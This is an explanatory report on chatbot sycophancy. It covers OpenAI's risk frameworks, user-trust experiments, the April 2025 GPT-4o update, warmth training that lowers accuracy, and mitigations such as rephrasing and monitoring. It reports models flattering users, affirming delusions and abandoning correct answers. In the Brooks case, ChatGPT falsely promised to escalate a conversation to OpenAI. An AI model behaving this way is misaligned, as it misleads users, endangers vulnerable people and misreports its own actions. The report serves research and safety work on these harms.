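OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. Measurability seems an unlikely reason, since researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. The requirements that harm be severe and that it be immediate or irreversible are harder to meet, because changes in opinion usually fade and people can correct them.

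Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company made the change. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader problem for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company had not even kept persuasion as a subject for further research.

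The bar for severe harm excludes much more than false beliefs, including the 100 deaths among a billion users in the invented example. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most serious risks get the attention they deserve, and that it handles lesser harms elsewhere. The framework is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI separates catastrophes from lesser harms than that it ranks physical harm above epistemic harm.

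In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law and the EU code. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but OpenAI does not yet estimate the severity or likelihood of this risk, although it does so for the other three. The company argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The framework defines harmful manipulation in terms of the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives election interference and influence operations as examples. A chatbot that validates one lonely user's delusion, without anyone having planned it, doesn't fit that definition well.

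This document's lower threshold includes risks of more than 50 deaths, but only from a single incident, so a hundred separate user deaths might not count. OpenAI's approach may change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

### The attorneys general's broader definition

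The attorneys general came closest to treating a misleading reply as a harm in itself. They defined a "delusional output" as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", whether or not anyone is hurt. They also listed "other delusional spirals" as a separate harm, after deaths, poisonings and hospital admissions.

The attorneys general made 16 demands, some modelled on the rules for dangerous consumer products. They wanted companies to test chatbots for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, keep a warning permanently on the screen, promptly notify users exposed to potentially harmful outputs, and recall a product if they can't control dangerous ones. Dave Sunday, one of the four who led the group, added in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) that companies have a responsibility to track the harm their products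 do.

In their letter, the attorneys general relied on existing state laws against defective products, missing warnings and deceptive business practices, and on laws that protect children online. They wrote that companies might be breaking these laws, but a court would have to decide whether they are.

The attorneys general's definition is also too broad to apply literally, since it covers even a wrong date for a battle. A company that told users about every false statement would send so many notices that people would stop reading them. The attorneys general demanded notices only for "potentially harmful" outputs, but they did not explain whether a false belief is harmful enough on its own to require one.

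## What reduces these harms?

The simplest protection would be for people to notice when a chatbot gives bad advice and stop relying on it. Many people use the same chatbot for months, so they have many chances to learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they learn this.

### Do users learn to discount bad advice?

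In the first two experiments, 251 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot running on GPT-4.5. In the first four chats, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, on a question the student felt unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer. Students in the first experiment saw the right answer after every chat, and those in the second never did.

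In a third experiment, the researchers chose a last question that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the chatbot was arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows how often students adopted that answer.

| Student's view of the last question | Saw the right answers after each chat? | Chatbot right in all four earlier chats | Chatbot wrong in all four earlier chats |
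|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's track record made no significant difference, although the students had some sense of it. In the second experiment, they thought the always-wrong chatbot made errors more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They also resisted many of the false claims in the early chats, which covered questions they felt sure about, but this didn't make them warier of the next claim.

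Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in a chatbot started high and fell only when they saw it make mistakes. The researchers had expected trust to grow as the chatbot proved reliable. Their fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When an adviser disagreed with participants on the first question, participants adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's answer 50% of the time.

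Feedback is clearly the strongest protection in these experiments, but it has two weaknesses. First, students who had just seen the chatbot get four out of four questions wrong still followed it 61% of the time when they were unsure, even though there were only two possible answers and its record was a reason to pick the other one. Second, feedback made a good chatbot's rare mistake more persuasive. When a chatbot that had been right four times gave a wrong answer, 67% of the students who knew its record gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Most people who use a good chatbot are like the students who knew its record, because they have seen that it is usually right.

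Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A person can check a chatbot's arithmetic in seconds but may need years to find out that its career advice was wrong, and Dana will never get a definitive answer about the lunch. She could test the chatbot on questions she already knows the answers to, but getting capital cities right would be little evidence that it judges family quarrels well.

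Warnings are much easier to give than feedback but seem to do much less. Jones and colleagues told their students that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. Without feedback, about nine in ten unsure students still followed a chatbot that had been wrong every time. Every student got the warning, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with, and it may have helped a little. According to the title of Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' paper, warning labels change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but not its influence. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, telling users about sycophancy reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it. Suspicion can also make people dismiss good advice, as it did when ChatGPT was correcting economic misconceptions.

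### Why people may rate a franker chatbot lower

If users can't easily detect errors, their ratings may not reward accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its standing instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, the "soft" sycophantic version to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the "hard" sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of the facts. The fourth version had no special instructions.

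All four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the standard version 59.6%, the soft version 44.7% and the hard version 8.7%.

Two hundred people then each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and less trustworthy than the standard one. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of five, compared with 4.41 for the standard version. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the standard one.

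These people did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no right answers, and the accuracy test was separate, so nobody saw the hard version give way on a fact. The instructions also changed both the chatbot's tone and how much it agreed, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked. If it was the tone, a company could keep the accuracy and recover some of the approval by making the chatbot more polite.

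The objective version also did little measurable good for the people who used it. It changed their opinions about as often as the other versions did. Users' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the standard version, but that result became uncertain after correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056). In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from a chatbot, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions of the chatbot. The emails were fairly easy to write, so frank criticism may have had little room to help.

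Carro (2024) found that sycophancy made people trust a chatbot less. The experiment asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question, but its use was optional for the other two. Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used the chatbot and followed its answer all three times, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

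The task probably explains part of the difference. Someone who wants to know a date gains nothing from hearing their own guess repeated, while someone discussing a four-day week may enjoy having their view supported. Carro's chatbot was also so openly agreeable that many participants noticed something was wrong, and half of them learned the correct answers as they went along.

The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Carro didn't test a version franker than standard ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how people would have rated one. Both studies compared a standard chatbot with a more sycophantic one, and neither found that people trusted the sycophantic one more. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants likewise rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. Standard chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people want.

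But distrust did not always protect Carro's participants. Sixteen people in the sycophantic group who never saw the correct answers followed the chatbot all three times, and 15 of them said afterwards that its answers were neither reliable nor accurate.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company relying too much on users' approval. The update included a reward signal based on users' ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

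Besides flattering users, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these testers' impressions against the good results and released the update.

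The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also said it would block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception, even if it couldn't measure them perfectly and users liked the model. That last promise matters most because the fault was partly that the model pleased users, so their approval could not have revealed it.

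Restoring the old version did not end the problem. In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversations in which ChatGPT told him that the fate of the world depended on him and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review.

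Companies will still have an incentive to make chatbots agree with users as long as they compare models partly by how much users like them. In Naveed and Fain's study, a company choosing by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate version. Anthropic faces a similar problem, since users gave above-average ratings to the Claude conversations most likely to distort their beliefs. A company that made its chatbot franker could also lose customers to one that didn't. But if users don't rate chatbots higher for extra sycophancy, ratings give companies no reason to increase it, though they also give them little reason to reduce it.

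### When friendliness costs accuracy

A company can also accidentally make its chatbot more sycophantic while trying to make it friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs, then compared each with its original on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

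The warm models made more mistakes, especially when the user was sad or already believed something false:

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 percentage points |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Most models will answer that coughing does not prevent a heart attack. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) gives an example in which a warm model's answer begins by calling coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

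The final version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with nearly the same results and a more cautious title. It also has a stronger control, because the researchers trained three of the models, instead of two, on cold versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from three points above the originals' to 13 points below, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. The summaries of both versions give the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, but the average increases on the four sets of questions were between about five and nine. The larger figures seem to describe the worst combinations of model and prompt.

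A warm tone need not mislead users. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers controlled what the replies endorsed, tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt. But training models for warmth changed what they claimed as well as how they sounded. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect this happens because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting one another, and models learn both habits from the same text. Instructing two of the models to be warm, instead of training them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

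A company could repeat its accuracy tests after any change to a chatbot's personality, using messages in which the user is sad and mistaken. The warm models scored almost the same as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would miss the problem. Making every chatbot cold would be a poor solution, since people in distress often need some warmth.

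### Changing the instructions or the question

Some of the gains from retraining a model may be possible with much less work. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 437 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. A standing instruction to be truthful cut its rate of sycophantic answers from 9.6% (42 answers) to 2.1% (nine). The paper's own, more elaborate system cut it to 1.4% (six). Gemini was harder to correct, with the full system reducing its rate from 46.0% to 14.2%.

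*The Granularity Gap* (2026) also found that a simple instruction worked better than a long reasoning procedure in seven of eight versions of Gemini. The instruction was not to agree with false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs.

*Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that having a model turn a user's statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The reduction was largest when a separate model did the rewriting. The researchers also gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content as a question or as a statement. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy was higher when the user sounded more certain, with "I am convinced" producing more than "I believe", and "I believe" more than a plain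 statement.

This may be because the institute's prompts had no clear factual answer. An instruction to be truthful gives a model clear guidance when a user says that coughing stops heart attacks, but less when a user says that a hobby is worth the money. Rewriting the prompt instead removes hints about which answer the user wants.

Users can ask a neutral question instead of stating a belief. For example, "Was it fair to shout at him?" would probably get a more useful reply than "I'm convinced he deserved it." Arguing with a chatbot is a less reliable way to test its answers, particularly if the user cites sources. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test in which objections that cited sources were the most effective at moving models from a right answer to a wrong one.

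Rewriting with a second model adds time and expense, and the neutral question may leave out distress that a good reply should acknowledge. UK AISI notes that some validation can be entirely appropriate, and hasn't yet tested how the method affects empathy or user satisfaction. Its tests used invented prompts and single replies, so they don't show whether the method would make people's beliefs more accurate.

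A user could also ask for the best case against their own view. Dana, for example, could ask how her brother might describe the lunch, a perspective that sycophantic replies tend to leave out. But a chatbot asked for objections will supply them whether or not they are good. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people who saw examples chosen to contradict their guesses found the rule only about half as often as those who saw random examples. Asking for the evidence on both sides is probably better than asking only for the opposing side.

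### When contradiction makes things worse

A chatbot that contradicts everyone is as uninformative as one that agrees with everyone, because its reply doesn't depend on who is right. Even a chatbot that contradicts the right people most of the time can do more harm than a flatterer. Suppose that 100 people each bring it a belief, that 80 of them are right, and that all of them accept its verdict:

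| Chatbot | Mistaken people it corrects | Correct people it misleads | People wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everyone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 |
| Contradicts 90% of the mistaken and 10% of the correct | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Contradicts 90% of the mistaken and 25% of the correct | 18 | 20 | 22 |

The last chatbot catches nearly every mistake but leaves more people wrong than the flattering one does, because it also misleads some of the people who were right, and they outnumbered the mistaken people four to one. The more often users are right to begin with, the more harm false contradictions do.

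In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, real people didn't accept every verdict from the chatbot, but many accepted false ones. Without feedback, more than a third of the students abandoned a correct answer they had been sure of, regardless of the chatbot's track record. Students who felt sure were less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, which is some protection. Those who felt only 50% confident were almost as likely to be swayed when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

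Tests of sycophancy can miss this drawback. Naveed and Fain's simulated user pushed wrong answers, so a model did well by standing firm, but the same firmness would be a fault if the user were right. In the test Iyer describes, models that gave way to the user moved to a correct answer about three times as often as to a wrong one. A model trained never to give way would have lost those corrections. Results on political opinions are no better a guide, because the disagreeable chatbots that made people's attitudes less extreme did not necessarily bring those people closer to the truth.

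Developers therefore need to measure how often a model wrongly contradicts people as well as how often it wrongly agrees with them. The chatbot's best reply to Dana's question may be to take no side, say that it has heard only one account, and suggest that she ask her mother, who was there.

### Breaks and filters for long conversations

An instruction that works at first may stop working later in a long conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had simulated users present delusional ideas to several models, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5. An instruction on the fourth turn to be honest made a model push back, but within a few turns it was affirming the ideas again. When Luthra showed it the same claims outside the conversation, it criticised them correctly. He suggests, but hasn't tested, that a brief correction cannot outweigh all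 the earlier replies in which the model agreed.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) similarly reports that, in conversations about delusions, models intervened less to protect the user after longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premise (a correlation of −0.44). Runs of hedged, indirect replies were associated with more intervention (+0.42). These correlations suggest that a chatbot can express doubt gently as long as it doesn't accept the premise, but they don't establish cause.

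If the chatbot's earlier replies are part of the problem, starting a new chat could help more than a lecture in the old one. A user could copy the central claim into an empty chat and ask whether it is true. This takes almost no effort, though it interrupts useful work and won't help much if the chatbot's memory carries the old conversation into the new one. Someone deep in a delusion may be the least willing to try it. The evidence comes from simulated users, so it shows that a new chat can change the chatbot's reply but not that it would change a real user's mind.

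Companies could instead watch for dangerous conversations and step in. Researchers at Stanford have proposed building filters into models to flag potentially harmful use, but acknowledge that privacy concerns could stand in the way (Stanford University, 2026). False alarms would also be common. If severe conversations were as frequent as in the Claude study, a filter that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 13 false alarms for every real case. That is acceptable if a flag only prompts the chatbot to suggest a break or start afresh, but much less so if it sends private conversations to a stranger.

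Detecting harmful messages also doesn't help unless someone acts on the results. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the messages ChatGPT had sent to Brooks, but his conversations with it continued for weeks.

Whether a chatbot encourages delusions still depends heavily on the model. When researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a delusional user, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model resisted them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. Because some models did well, a company whose chatbot does badly on such a test can't reasonably claim that nobody knows how to build a better one.
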